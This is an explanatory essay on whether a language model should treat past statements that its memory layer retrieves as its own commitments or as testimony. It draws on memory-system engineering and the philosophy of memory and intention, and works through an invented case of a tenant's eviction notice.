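# Does a language model treat its retrieved past statements as its own commitments or as testimony?

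## How a model's past statements come back to it, and three ways to take them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models, and many assistants now have a memory feature, which saves material from past conversations and adds some of it to the model's input in later ones. Some of that material is the model's own past statements. A person who finds a letter she wrote last spring can stand by it, treat it as evidence of what she thought then, or deny having written it. A language model can respond in any of these ways too. Which response it gives, and which it should give, affects how far people can rely on what an assistant told them a month ago.

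A *session* is one continuous conversation or run, whose full text is available to the model until software cuts or summarises it. The *memory layer* is the software that stores text from past sessions and inserts selected parts into the prompt, which is the text the model receives. A *retrieved statement* is something recorded as said by the model in an earlier session and inserted into its prompt in a later one. This includes statements that were recorded incorrectly.

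The example used throughout is invented. In May, a tenant shows an assistant a notice from her landlord. The assistant says the notice is invalid because it gives her less time than the law requires, and promises to remind her of the appeal deadline if she returns. In June, she opens a new session and asks for help with a letter to the landlord. The memory layer retrieves both the judgement and the promise.

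### What a model keeps between calls

Ordinarily, a model keeps nothing between calls except its weights, the numbers set in training, which don't change with use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents this as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a, with no variable that carries history to the next call. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes the same thing in a coding assistant. At every call, the client program sends the provider's servers the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the complete message history. The servers process all of it, the reply is added to the history, and the next call sends everything again. An assistant that seems to remember what the tenant asked two minutes ago is reading her question again.

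The companies that sell access to models describe them in the same way. OpenAI calls each text request "independent and stateless", and although it will store a conversation on a developer's behalf, it still bills the earlier turns as input each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* adds a detail that bears directly on authorship: the earlier messages that appear under the assistant's name need not have come from the model at all, since a developer can write them. Even inside a single session, then, a model's "own words" are whatever text the application has filed under its name. (The extreme case is a *prefill*, text placed in the model's own turn that the model did not generate and that it then continues. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that end in one, but a developer can still invent the turns before that.)

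It is easy to read too much into the word "stateless." *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes the memory in the weights, a frozen and lossy compression of the training data, from the memory in the context, which lasts only as long as the text stays there. It distinguishes both from the logs, profiles and indices that a product keeps outside the model and feeds back selectively. The tenant's May session is stored outside the model in this way, and nothing about it is in the weights.

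A model therefore usually loses whatever it worked out but did not write down. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a model that hosts the game and must choose a secret word. Suppose the transcript fits two words, and the player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. A host that works only from the transcript has the same distribution over replies whichever word it chose, so that distribution cannot be right for both. The researchers also split games into parallel branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether the word was some alternative that fit equally well. Ordinary chat models answered inconsistently, as did four systems that store and search past text. An agent with a private notebook that persisted between turns did much better.

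The result depends on the application discarding the model's private reasoning after each turn. This was the standard arrangement, though OpenAI now lets some models carry earlier reasoning forward. Suppose the reasoning is discarded, and the May assistant checked the tenant's notice period in private and wrote down only its conclusion. Then even a complete transcript contains the conclusion but not the reasons for it. The June model can supply reasons of its own, but it has no record of the ones the May assistant used.

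### What a memory layer does

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), describes three operations, which are forming memories, letting the store evolve, and retrieving from it. Splitting retrieval into selecting text and inserting it gives four steps: write, store, select and insert.

First, during the May session or after it, software saves something from the conversation. It may copy the whole text, but Hu and colleagues define memory formation as selective, meaning that the system extracts what looks useful later and leaves the rest. In a test system described in *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026), a small model reads the conversation forty turns at a time and fills in typed records, each with a content line, a supporting quotation, the speaker's role, the turn number and a confidence score. The types include decisions, to-dos, key facts and reminders,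 but not promises, so the assistant's promise to the tenant would have to be recorded as a to-do or a reminder, if the small model extracted it at all.

The system then stores what it wrote. It may later merge duplicate entries, resolve conflicts between them and discard those that seem of little use. By June, the entry about the notice may differ from the one the software wrote in May, even though nobody has spoken to the tenant in between.

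When she returns, her new message becomes a search query. In An's pipeline, the software compares the query with every stored item by similarity of meaning and by shared keywords. It takes the thirty best candidates, has a second model re-rank them, and keeps fifteen. *CALMem* (2026), a design for conversational memory, works with roughly 750 tokens of history per turn (a token is a word or a piece of one). A request for help with a letter about a notice resembles the judgement on the notice much more than a promise about an appeal, so a search could easily return the judgement without the promise. The example assumes that it returns both.

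Insertion places the chosen text in the prompt, where it may appear among the standing instructions, as a tool's output, or as an earlier turn in the conversation. *CALMem* does all of this in the application, "invisible to the model". The June model cannot inspect the search, the store or the original session. It has only the inserted text and any labels a developer attached, such as the turn numbers and dates that An's pipeline supplies.

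### The forms in which a statement returns

The full transcript loses the least information. It keeps the assistant's exact wording, the tenant's questions and the order of events, though it usually omits the private reasoning. But a model can take in only so much text at once, so years of sessions will not fit, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that response quality falls as a conversation grows.

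A search excerpt preserves the original wording without the surrounding conversation. An's system cuts conversations into pieces of 512 characters, about the length of a short paragraph, so the piece containing "the notice is invalid" may leave out the "if" that came before it or the correction ten minutes later. *CALMem* makes a related point about searching conversations as if they were document collections: each part of a conversation depends on its place in the order.

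Extracted records and summaries lose the original wording. An opens with the example of a user telling a programming assistant, "Please use type hints everywhere", which a summary turns into a note that the user prefers type hints, dropping "everywhere". In a test that planted facts in artificial conversations, a system that relied on rolling summaries gave the exact expected answer 14.0% of the time, against 91.0% for one that retrieved the verbatim text. Exact matching counts correct paraphrases as wrong, so the more informative comparison is on two public benchmarks of long conversations, where a model judged whether the answers were correct. An held the rest of the pipeline fixed and changed only what it stored.

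| What the system stored | LoCoMo (699 questions) | LongMemEval-S (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim pieces | 43.9% | 67.4% |
| Extracted records | 28.0% | 45.4% |
| The whole conversation in the prompt | 59.9% | 60.6% |

The gap remained with a stronger extracting model. These benchmarks mostly test facts from the conversation and do not separately test what an assistant asserted or undertook, so it is an extrapolation to say that a model's own statements suffer equally. They may suffer more, because the force of a statement often depends on small words. For example, "appeal deadline discussed" keeps the topic of "I will raise the deadline if you come back" but drops the commitment.

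Summaries also appear within long sessions, through a process developers call *compaction*. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, when a conversation passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default), the model writes a summary, and later requests continue from that summary without the text before it. Developers can keep the latest turns word for word, and they can replace the default summarising instructions if those lose something important. After compaction, a model is in much the same position towards its earlier statements as the June assistant, because it can no longer see the original text.

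Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, gives a worked example in which promises are lost. An assistant works through five customer-support tickets, and the software compacts the history twice. One customer has received the wrong product. The first summary records that the drafted reply told him the logistics team would arrange the correct item and offered to pass on a new address. The second summary keeps his name, the order number, the category, the priority and the team, and marks the ticket complete, but omits both promises. This is sensible for clearing a queue, but if the customer wrote back about the address, the assistant would have no record of its offer.

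A summary can also lose the record of where it came from. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, Waites (2026) set the threshold to zero so that a single message triggered compaction, then asked the agent whether its context had been compacted. The agent said it had not. It could describe the summary accurately but explained it as a "briefing or recap" that the system supplies at the start of a conversation. When Waites added one line giving the number of compactions so far, the same model with the same instructions answered correctly. This is one informal exchange, and it doesn't directly show anything about the tenant, but it illustrates how much a model's account of a text's origin can depend on a label. Outsiders also can't read some stored forms. For example, the compacted item that OpenAI returns is encrypted, and the company describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable".

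The last form is the model's own notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model issues commands to create, edit or delete files, the developer's application carries them out, and later sessions read the files back. The notes contain only what the model recorded, worded for its own later use and not for the tenant. They are also easy to overwrite, because the edit command replaces an old line with a new one. If the June model changed "notice invalid" to "notice valid", a July session would find no sign that the assistant had ever held the other view, and so would have no reason to tell the tenant that its view had changed.

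### Adopting, treating as testimony, disowning

A *commitment* is a stance that the speaker is answerable for and that stays in force until the speaker withdraws it or is released from it. *Testimony* is a statement taken as evidence and weighted by how reliable its source is. The tenant's assistant has made a judgement about the notice and a promise about its own future conduct. The notice is valid or invalid regardless of what anyone has said about it, but the promise exists only because the assistant made it.

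*Adopting* a retrieved statement means treating it as one's own commitment. If the June assistant adopts the judgement, it starts the letter from the position that the notice is invalid, as it told her in May. It also raises the appeal deadline without being asked, because it said it would.

An assistant that treats the record as testimony judges how reliable the source is. It might give the record some weight because earlier assistant sessions get notice periods right fairly often and this one gave a reason, but the notice is available, and reading it is better. This fits the diary model, the view that memory gives a person evidence of what they used to think, as a diary would. The promise is harder to treat as testimony, because it is evidence only that somebody undertook to raise a deadline. The assistant may still raise it because a tenant in dispute with her landlord needs to know the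 date, or because she may be counting on the reminder, but not because it considers itself bound by the promise.

An assistant can *disown* a past statement by denying that the statement is its own ("An earlier system told you that") or by denying any memory of it ("I have no memory of past conversations"). In either case, it may then ignore the record completely or use it as it would use a stranger's remark.

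An assistant need not treat the two statements alike. It can coherently keep the promise and recheck the judgement, as a human adviser might after a month's leave.

### Four working tests

When the May judgement was correct, all three treatments can lead to the same letter. Telling them apart requires situations where they lead to different results. The four tests below are original to this report.

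| Test | Adopting | Treating as testimony | Disowning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does authorship add weight beyond reliability? | Yes | No | No, and it may subtract weight |
| Does the model leave the statement in force until there is reason to reopen it? | Yes | Only while checking costs more than it is worth | No |
| Does it announce a change of mind as a withdrawal? | "I told you it was invalid. I take that back." | "The record from May looks mistaken." | Gives the new answer with no link to the old |
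| Does it answer for the statement when challenged? | Gives grounds or accepts fault | Explains how far the record deserved trust | Declines |

The test of weight can be made numerical. Suppose a source calls 80% of invalid notices invalid, and also 20% of valid ones. By Bayes' rule, its verdict of "invalid" multiplies the odds of invalidity by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a reader who began at even odds should end at 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. Suppose a model then receives this verdict twice, once as a stranger's and once as its own. If it ends at 80% in the first case and 90% in the second, its odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1, so presenting the verdict as its own has raised the odds by a factor of 2.25. The comparison is fair only if the model takes both sources to be equally reliable. A model with good reason to think itself more reliable than the stranger may trust its own verdict more without treating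 it as a commitment. It may also have reason to trust its own verdict less. If it has just reread the notice and reached a verdict, its May verdict adds little, because the same weights are liable to repeat the same mistake.

Commitment and testimony differ in what it takes to reopen a past statement. A committed speaker needs a reason to reconsider it, such as a second page of the notice that the tenant had overlooked. A careful reader of testimony needs no new reason and can recheck it whenever accuracy matters and checking is easy. An assistant may also skip the check merely to save effort, which can look like commitment, so the test works best when the notice is already in the context. The promise stands until the assistant keeps it or the tenant says she no longer needs the reminder.

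The withdrawal test matters to the tenant because she may have acted on the May judgement. If she stopped looking for another flat and the notice turns out to be valid, a correct answer in June helps her only if she understands that it replaces the earlier one. An assistant that writes a letter based on the new answer, without telling her that its answer has changed, may leave her believing both.

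Answering for a statement is the hardest of these to judge from the outside. Suppose the tenant comes back angry because she let the deadline pass after the assistant assured her that the notice was void. A fluent apology is weak evidence, since a model trained to be agreeable might apologise for words it never produced. A useful test therefore includes *self-attribution* of false statements, in which the model is shown something it did not say as if it were its own, and checks whether the model's acceptance of fault depends on the record, the truth or only the tenant's tone.

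The tests can also give mixed results. An assistant might say "I told you" throughout, withdraw its error and apologise for it, but still give its past verdict the same weight it would give a stranger's.

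## The case for treating a retrieved statement as the model's own commitment

Philosophers developed most of the arguments for adopting a retrieved statement with people in mind. They asked what entitles someone to keep believing or intending something after she stops thinking about it, and several concluded that she doesn't have to establish it again. If that conclusion also applies to a language model, the June assistant may start the tenant's letter from the judgement it gave in May, and it owes the tenant the reminder.

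### Memory that adds no premise

At line forty of a proof, a mathematician uses line three, which she checked ten minutes ago and has stopped thinking about. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues in "Content Preservation" (1993) that memory supplies line three itself, with the force it had when she judged it true. It adds no premise about her, her memory or her past, such as "I remember establishing line three, and my memory is usually right". Christensen and Kornblith reject much of Burge's position in *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* (1997), but they quote his reason for this claim, which is that all reasoning that takes time uses memory, so if the mere possibility of a lapse obliged a thinker to add premises about memory, no reasoning would be free of them.

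Burge called this *purely preservative memory*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, it preserves a content for later use, along with the thinker's attitude to it and its warrant, which is whatever makes the belief reasonable. It differs from remembering an episode in one's own life and from recalling a fact. Burge applied the point beyond proofs. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, attributes to him the broader view that someone who formed a belief rationally and has merely kept it is still rational to hold it, even if she has forgotten her reasons, unless she has acquired a special reason to give it up.

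The June assistant should therefore start from the premise that the tenant's notice is invalid, as the mathematician starts from line three. It should not reason that the notice is probably invalid because that was the conclusion of a May session and such conclusions are usually right.

Burge was not discussing language models, but his argument applies to them with particular force. If a model could treat the text it rereads at each call only as a report from a source of known reliability, it could never reason across two calls without adding premises about its own track record. Requiring those premises in the middle of a calculation would be odd. An advocate of adoption can reasonably ask why a statement's status should change at the end of a session, since a product's designers chose that boundary. One answer is that the supporting steps are still visible within a session and mostly gone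 in the next, which is a real difference but one of degree.

However, the argument does not support extra confidence, because memory on Burge's account preserves warrant without increasing it. If the May verdict deserved 80% confidence, a model that raises it to 90% because the verdict is its own has added confidence that memory cannot justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes a related worry that, if having believed something is itself a reason to go on believing it, a belief could gain support merely by staying in memory beside the original evidence. McGrath replies that the belief may become harder to defeat without becoming better supported. A model that adopts a past judgement should therefore keep it at the confidence it originally deserved until there is reason to reopen it. The test of weight set out earlier would detect the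 habit of adding confidence to a judgement because it is the model's own, which this argument does not justify.

Burge also holds that an earlier step supports a conclusion only if memory retains it as the reasoner's own. Otherwise, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasoner would have to acquire the warrant again each time she used the step. So the argument applies to the June assistant only if that assistant is, in whatever sense matters, the same reasoner that read the notice in May.

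### Assurances and settled intentions

Burge's account leaves open why an earlier judgement should have any claim on a later self. Hinchman, in *The Role of Assurance in Judgment and Memory*, answers that judging something is partly a matter of offering an assurance. Someone who judges that the notice is invalid anticipates trusting herself on the question after she has lost the evidence. She therefore takes herself to be worth trusting, which Hinchman describes as an invitation to her later self. This invitation is not inner speech, because a person who "tells herself" something is usually trying to convince herself and has not yet made the judgement. The assurance also connects memory with testimony, since the trustworthiness she claims towards her later self is what ought to lead other people to accept her word.

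If Hinchman is right, the June assistant cannot easily dismiss the May judgement. In May the assistant invited the tenant to rely on what it told her, so a later assistant that will not rely on it has to explain why she should have. But the account fits a model imperfectly. It concerns a judge who has lost the evidence, whereas the tenant may still have the notice. It also requires the judge to look ahead, which a model answering a question in May probably does not do, especially if its prompt does not mention later sessions. The account fits best when a model writes a note through a memory tool, because it writes that note for a session that will not have the conversation.

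For plans, the leading account is Michael Bratman's, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone who has decided to take the early train does not normally ask herself every hour whether to take it, and Bratman argued that this is rational. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own at other times. Someone who reconsidered every intention whenever it came to mind would get little done, and nobody could plan around her. It therefore makes sense to leave intentions alone unless something relevant turns up, even if reconsidering one would occasionally have led to a better choice. Bratman did not claim that intending to do something creates a new reason to do it, so on his account a foolish plan is still foolish after someone adopts it.

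The argument from limited time is weak for a model, which can reconsider a small decision in seconds. The argument from coordination is as strong as it is for people, because the tenant has plans that depend on what the assistant will do. The assistant has also made her a promise. It could drop an intention by changing its mind, but it needs her to release it from a promise.

### Making up one's mind, and looking it up

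The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers by thinking about the world, as she would if asked whether there will be one, and not by inspecting her mind. Richard Moran built on this in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the best-known statement of *agentialism*, the view that people have special knowledge of their own beliefs because they make up their own minds. The question "do I believe this?" is *transparent* because a person normally answers it by answering "is this true?" When she *avows* the belief, she commits herself to its truth rather than merely reporting a fact about her psychology.

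Moran contrasted this with a patient whose analyst persuades her, on good evidence, that she believes someone close to her has betrayed her. She can accept that she has the belief, but when she considers whether the person did betray her, she may conclude that he did not. She knows of the belief as another person might, and cannot avow it.

Agentialism supports the case for adoption in one respect. An assistant that tells the tenant "I think the notice is invalid" takes a position, and she can ask for its reasons and hold it to the answer. This doesn't require an accurate report of what goes on inside the model, which helps because the accuracy of such reports is uncertain. But saying the words may not be enough to make a commitment. Burge discussed thoughts of the form "I am hereby committing myself to the view that writing requires concentration". According to the Internet Encyclopedia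 of Philosophy, on his account a person can think this, believe she means it, and still fail to commit herself. Likewise, an assistant can write "I stand by that" and then write a letter that assumes the opposite.

For a *retrieved* statement, agentialism seems to point away from adoption. Suppose the tenant asks in June, "Do you still think it's invalid?" By transparency, the assistant should look at the notice. The stored line bears on a different question, namely what an assistant thought in May, and an assistant that answered from the line alone would be in the patient's position, attributing a belief to itself on documentary evidence. (The philosopher David Barnett's argument about memory and diaries, which belongs to the case for testimony, presses on the same point.)

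A defender of adoption can reply that a commitment, unlike a mood, stays in force until the speaker withdraws it, whether or not anyone has it in mind. A woman who finds a loan agreement with her signature on it learns from it that she owes money, rather than using it to estimate whether she is the sort of person who would want to repay. The agreement is evidence of a debt that is still in force, and transparency does not require her to decide afresh whether to owe it.

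This reply works for the promise. The June assistant can see from the record what it owes the tenant, and there is no further question of whether it "believes" the promise. The reply works less well for the judgement. The assistant is still answerable for the claim it made in May, and must support it or take it back. It doesn't follow that the assistant should still believe the claim or avoid rereading the notice. If anything, being answerable for the claim gives it more reason to check.

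All this assumes that the speaker in June is the speaker from May. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle about two characters, Ric and Vic, that tests this assumption. Ric has many beliefs stored in memory. A demon creates Vic, an exact mental duplicate of Ric with no past. If past believing is what justifies continued belief, nothing justifies Vic's beliefs when he is created, because he has never believed anything before. A June session is rather like Vic, since it begins with statements it did not form. But the tenant's record comes from an actual reading of her notice, while Vic has no past that his beliefs could have come from. It is still unsettled whether that reading belongs to the June session.

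### Locating the agent in what it stores

Some engineers who build long-running agents answer this question by defining the agent so that it outlasts any session. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent as P = (I, M, B), where I is a stored representation of its identity, M is its private memory and unfinished work, and B is its body, meaning its versioned code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness (the software that calls the model and runs its tools), the host machine and the chat accounts through which people reach the agent are all replaceable. Replacing the model is then a migration, and the same agent continues if the identity and body keep their versions, the memory extends its earlier history, and only one authorised copy carries on.

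Zhao and Zhao list commitments among the things that can enter M, alongside selected facts, relationships and pending work. On this view, if the company behind the tenant's assistant changed models between May and June, the promise would pass to the new model, provided the memory layer had stored it. This would meet Burge's condition in a way the weights cannot, because the same weights serve many users at once and nothing in them ties the assistant to this tenant and her notice.

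In one test, Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced Codex with Claude Code (coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic that run different models) and Slack with Telegram. The identity and memory records, the software version and 22 past task numbers all survived. No task was outstanding, so the test did not show whether one model would keep an undertaking made by another. A supervised study came closer: a Codex model computed a subtotal, the software paused the task, an agent running on Muse resumed and finished it, and a Codex model then recalled the result. Zhao and Zhao could not identify Muse's underlying model. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without migration. In another case, the researchers killed a worker before it replied, and a second worker completed the same task once.

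These were small arithmetic jobs that the system's developers ran, with a human operator relaying the exchanges with Muse. They show that software can carry unfinished work from one model to another, but not that the second model treated the work as its own. It didn't need to, because the stored task supplied the next step. Zhao and Zhao claim only "mechanical continuity" for the tested cases, and they use "identity" in a functional sense that implies nothing about personhood.

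Foster (2026) makes a more general case in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*. Foster distinguishes an ordinary program's state from an agent's memory, defined as state interpreted as part of the agent's continuing identity, including its beliefs, experience, commitments and goals. A language model without memory is not an agent on this definition. Foster also suggests, as a condition of correct behaviour, that an agent should never hold two conflicting commitments at once. That condition applies across sessions only if the commitments from May and June belong to the same agent.

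Neither work implies that an agent is simply its memory. Zhao and Zhao treat memory as one of three parts of an agent, and Foster treats it as one of four, alongside goals, a component that generates plans, and an interface to the environment. Foster also says that an agent must weigh where its memories came from, because someone could plant hostile text in the store that redirects the agent much later. He leaves open whether an agent whose memory moves to a new substrate is still the same agent. Zhao and Zhao insist that copying memory does not copy authority. If the tenant pasted her May conversation into a rival company's assistant, that assistant would have the words of the promise but would not have made it.

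The view has an awkward consequence if it is the whole account of commitment. If the memory layer never saved the promise, then the agent, as defined by its stored state, no longer had that commitment after May. The tenant, who remembers the promise, would not accept that.

### What the tenant has relied on

Suppose that between May and June she cancelled an appointment with a housing adviser and left the appeal deadline out of her diary, because the assistant had offered to bring it up. She sees one assistant with one name, in an app that advertises its memory, and cannot see the sessions, searches and summaries behind it.

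The assistant invited her to act on what it told her, and she reasonably did. If the June assistant disowns the May statements, the loss falls on her, though she was least able to foresee it. So whoever speaks to her in June under the same name should take on the May statements as commitments. This argument holds even if the June assistant remembers nothing and runs on a different model. Professional firms already work this way: when a solicitor retires, her clients expect her successor to honour the undertakings she gave them.

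A sceptic may accept all this and still deny that the commitment is the *model's*. The firm's obligation belongs to the firm, so perhaps this one belongs to the company that runs the assistant. And an assistant that did not regard the promise as its own could still remind her because it can see that she is counting on it. But adoption lets her rely on the promise in advance. If each session decided afresh whether her reliance mattered enough, the May promise would have been only a forecast of what later sessions might find worthwhile, and she would have been unwise to leave the date out of her diary.

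The argument from reliance applies to what the assistant told her, even if the memory layer lost it, but not to a promise that a faulty summary invented or a private note she never saw. If she mentions in June that the assistant offered a reminder and no record of the offer exists, the assistant therefore has a reason to take her word for it, at least where keeping the supposed promise would take almost no effort.

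### A conclusion without its reasons

Suppose the May assistant mistakenly counted the notice period from the day she uploaded the notice instead of the day she received it, and so found the period too short. The memory layer kept "notice invalid" but not the calculation. If the June assistant adopts that verdict, nothing in the record will expose the error, and the letter it writes may add another entry to the store that an assistant could retrieve in July.

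The philosophy of memory has a version of this problem. People forget not only their evidence but also the flaws in it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one philosopher's summary of the result, "garbage in, garbage out". On Burge's account, too, memory cannot repair a bad belief. But this doesn't help the June assistant much, because it cannot tell from the record alone whether a verdict was well founded or careless.

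McGrath defends keeping the belief even so. In McGrath's example, a man came to believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic war because his six-year-old told him so. The belief is false, and he had good reason to doubt his source. Years later he has forgotten where it came from and has met no evidence either way. McGrath argues that he is now rational to keep it, because from his perspective giving it up would make as little sense as giving up most of the history he knows, whose sources he has also forgotten. This is *epistemic conservatism*, the view that keeping a belief is to some degree justified in itself until a special reason arises to drop it. On this view, a model that treats its retrieved statements as its own commitments will preserve some errors, but a thinker who discarded every belief whose reasons she had forgotten would have very few left.

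The reply is strong for people and weaker for assistants. McGrath's standard is what makes sense given what the believer currently has to work with, and the man has only his memory. The June assistant often has the notice, or can ask the tenant for it, and can count the days again in seconds, so by McGrath's standard it should do so. McGrath also does not treat general sceptical worries, such as the thought that one's memory might be faulty, as reasons to abandon a belief. But An measured losses when a system kept extracted records in place of the original text, and those losses are specific evidence about how particular software fails.

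A sound verdict can also lose its justification in storage. Christensen and Kornblith imagine Sophie and Sam, who both came to believe, for good reasons, that the Vikings reached America before Columbus. Both have forgotten those reasons and remember the claim only because it fits their other beliefs about the Vikings. Sophie's other beliefs come from an excellent course, and Sam's come from a crackpot who credits the Vikings with the electric light bulb. Christensen and Kornblith judge Sophie's belief justified and Sam's not, even though he first formed it for good reasons. A model can end up in Sam's position because memory layers merge and discard entries. The May verdict might survive mainly because it matches a collection of doubtful notes about the landlord.

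Keeping a belief accurate can also mean changing it as time passes. In *Is Memory Preservation?*, Matthen describes believing that Rob Feenie was the executive chef of a Vancouver restaurant. When a friend told him that someone else had the job, he came to believe that Feenie *used to be* the chef. He had forgotten nothing, but the new belief needed information that the old one did not contain. Similarly, an assistant's statement that "The notice gives you too little time" may stay true of that document, but "You don't need to move out yet" was a claim about May. If the landlord has since served a second notice, an assistant that repeats the stored sentence in June is making a claim that it never made in May.

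Treating a retrieved verdict as its own commitment can keep a model from growing more certain each time it restates the verdict. In the earlier example, a source's verdict of "invalid" moved even odds to 4 to 1. If the sessions in June and July each restate the verdict and a later model counts all three entries as independent reports, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98% confidence, based on one reading. A thinker who merely preserves the judgement stays at 4 to 1 however often she repeats it. A careful reader of testimony would also discount the repetitions, provided that the labels showed their common origin.

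None of these replies corrects the original miscount, and only a recount will find it. So the assistant can reasonably adopt its earlier judgement by default when the evidence is out of reach, but this doesn't excuse it from checking the notice when the notice is in the prompt. Ownership still matters after the recount, because an assistant that regards the May verdict as its own will tell the tenant that it was wrong, and she can go back to looking for a flat. Losing the reasons matters much less for the promise, since the assistant can remind her of the deadline without knowing why it offered to. If she has already appealed, she can tell it not to bother.

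## The case for treating a retrieved statement as testimony

The case for adoption relies heavily on a comparison with human memory. A mathematician may use line three of her proof without asking how reliable she is, because she has kept the line in mind. A model that starts a session with a stored line in its prompt, by contrast, has only read it. If that difference matters, the June assistant should treat "the notice is invalid" as it would a colleague's opinion, weighting it by how often such opinions are right.

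### The detective and his diary

The philosopher David Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), compares three situations. A detective concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later reports this to the chief of police without reviewing the clues. Whether the detective is justified still depends on whether the clues were good. The chief has never seen them, so whether he is justified depends on his reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten both the conclusion and the clues, and he reads in his long-lost diary that Plum did it. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the same position as the chief.

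This relies on a view of testimony that Barnett defends and calls *naive*. A listener first learns only that somebody said something. To reasonably believe what was said, she needs some justification for thinking the speaker is sincere and reliable. Suppose Sherlock tells her one thing and Clouseau tells her another. Sherlock has excellent reasons for his claim and Clouseau has bad ones, but she knows nothing that favours either man. It would be irrational for her to believe Sherlock and doubt Clouseau, so Sherlock's reasons cannot be what justifies her in believing him.

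On the *diary model*, memory works the same way. A person first becomes aware that she seems to remember something. She can move from there to believing it only if she is justified in thinking that her memory records her judgements faithfully and that her judgements tend to be true. Barnett traces the model to Descartes, who held that most memories lie outside the mind, in folds of the brain, and he also finds it in recent philosophers such as John Pollock. Pollock's reason was that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so someone who reaches the end of a long argument no longer has its premises in mind and must rely on seeming to remember the steps.

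Barnett rejects this diary model of memory. Suppose a woman forms one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones, and by Wednesday she has forgotten nothing and learned nothing new. The diary model has to count the two beliefs as equally justified, since she seems to remember both and her memory is equally reliable for each. But she still has her bad reasons for the second belief and could give it up by thinking about them. Barnett argues that memory keeps a belief together with the reasons for it, even while the person is thinking about something else. Someone who reads a diary entry she has forgotten no longer has the old belief and its reasons in mind, so she forms a new belief, and her reason for it is that she found the entry.

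### On which side retrieved text falls

Just before the memory layer inserted the line, the June assistant had no view to preserve, because its weights contain nothing about this tenant or her notice. It first forms a view when it reads the line, and its reason is that the line is in the record. Under Barnett's distinction, this matches the case of the detective with his diary. The software carried forward only the words, whereas preservative memory, on which the case for adoption relied, would also have carried forward the grounds.

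Barnett's case of two diary entries makes the consequence clearer. Suppose the tenant's record also contains a verdict from May that the landlord must return her deposit. The assistant reached this verdict carefully, but it miscounted days when it reached the verdict on the notice. In June, both appear as single lines in the same format. If the assistant has no reason to prefer either line, it cannot reasonably rely on one and doubt the other. This is a problem for the idea that it should hold each verdict with the confidence the verdict originally deserved, because it cannot tell how much that was and can only use what it knows about entries of this kind.

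Even if the assistant is to blame for the bad entry because it wrote both, that blame does not help a reader pick out the careless one. Barnett rejects a similar argument about people, the *responsibility account*. The tenant may therefore be right to hold the assistant answerable for its May verdict, even though this gives the June assistant no reason to believe the verdict.

A better reply is that the store might be part of the assistant's mind. In an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which Barnett adapts, Otto has chronic memory loss and writes everything in a notebook. On Monday he learns from a trusted source that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and the source. Clark and Chalmers argue that on Tuesday Otto already believes the museum is there, because he uses the notebook as other people use memory. Barnett doubts that the notebook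 works the way memory does, but he accepts that if Otto's mind does extend to it, looking up the address is remembering. Otto's reason for believing the address would then be his source's word, not the notebook entry. Engineers who define an agent partly by its stored memory could say the same of the tenant's assistant.

Two facts about memory layers weaken the comparison. Otto chooses what to write and can look up any of it at will, whereas separate software selects the assistant's entries, may reword them and may fail to return them. Otto's notebook also contains his source, while the tenant's record has lost the calculation. So even if the store is part of the assistant's mind, it holds a conclusion without its grounds. Barnett's argument about people covers only easy cases, in which nobody has forgotten anything, though he expects the diary model to help explain cases of forgotten evidence.

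Even someone who rejects the diary model for people has a further reason to apply it to language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories *time-slice* if they hold that the past affects what someone is justified in believing now only through the traces it has left in the present. Critics of these theories imagine two people who end a long piece of reasoning in identical mental states, although one made a mistake on the way. It seems wrong to call them equally justified, but even if they aren't, a thinker can only act on a difference she can detect. Two June sessions with the same weights, settings and prompt have the same distribution over replies, even if one session's record came from a real reading of the notice and the other's was forged. A rule to trust genuine entries is useless to the model unless something in the prompt marks them as genuine.

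This argument doesn't make everything a model rereads testimony. Until the May session ended or the software compacted it, the grounds for the verdict were still in the model's context, so the model was closer to the detective who still knows his clues.

### Notes that reopen the question

The diary model concerns beliefs, but the philosopher Thor Grünbaum makes a related point about intentions in *Memory and Commitment to Do*. Someone who stops for lunch while assembling an Ikea wardrobe can go back to it afterwards without deciding again to build it. Grünbaum argues that she must therefore have kept the commitment itself, not only a description of it. If she had only the description, she would still have to decide whether to act on it.

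He illustrates this with Leonard Shelby from the film *Memento*, who cannot form new long-term memories and leaves himself notes. When Shelby reads "Find him and kill him", he cannot tell whether he once intended this, whether he has already done it, or whether it was an order for someone else. Grünbaum argues that storing the notes inside Shelby's brain would not help. The reader of a message from a past self should consider what it means and whether to act on it. An agent that has to do this every time has no stable intentions, since stability means not reconsidering a decision. For the same reason, Grünbaum doubts that calendars and electronic reminders could replace this kind of memory in someone who had lost it completely.

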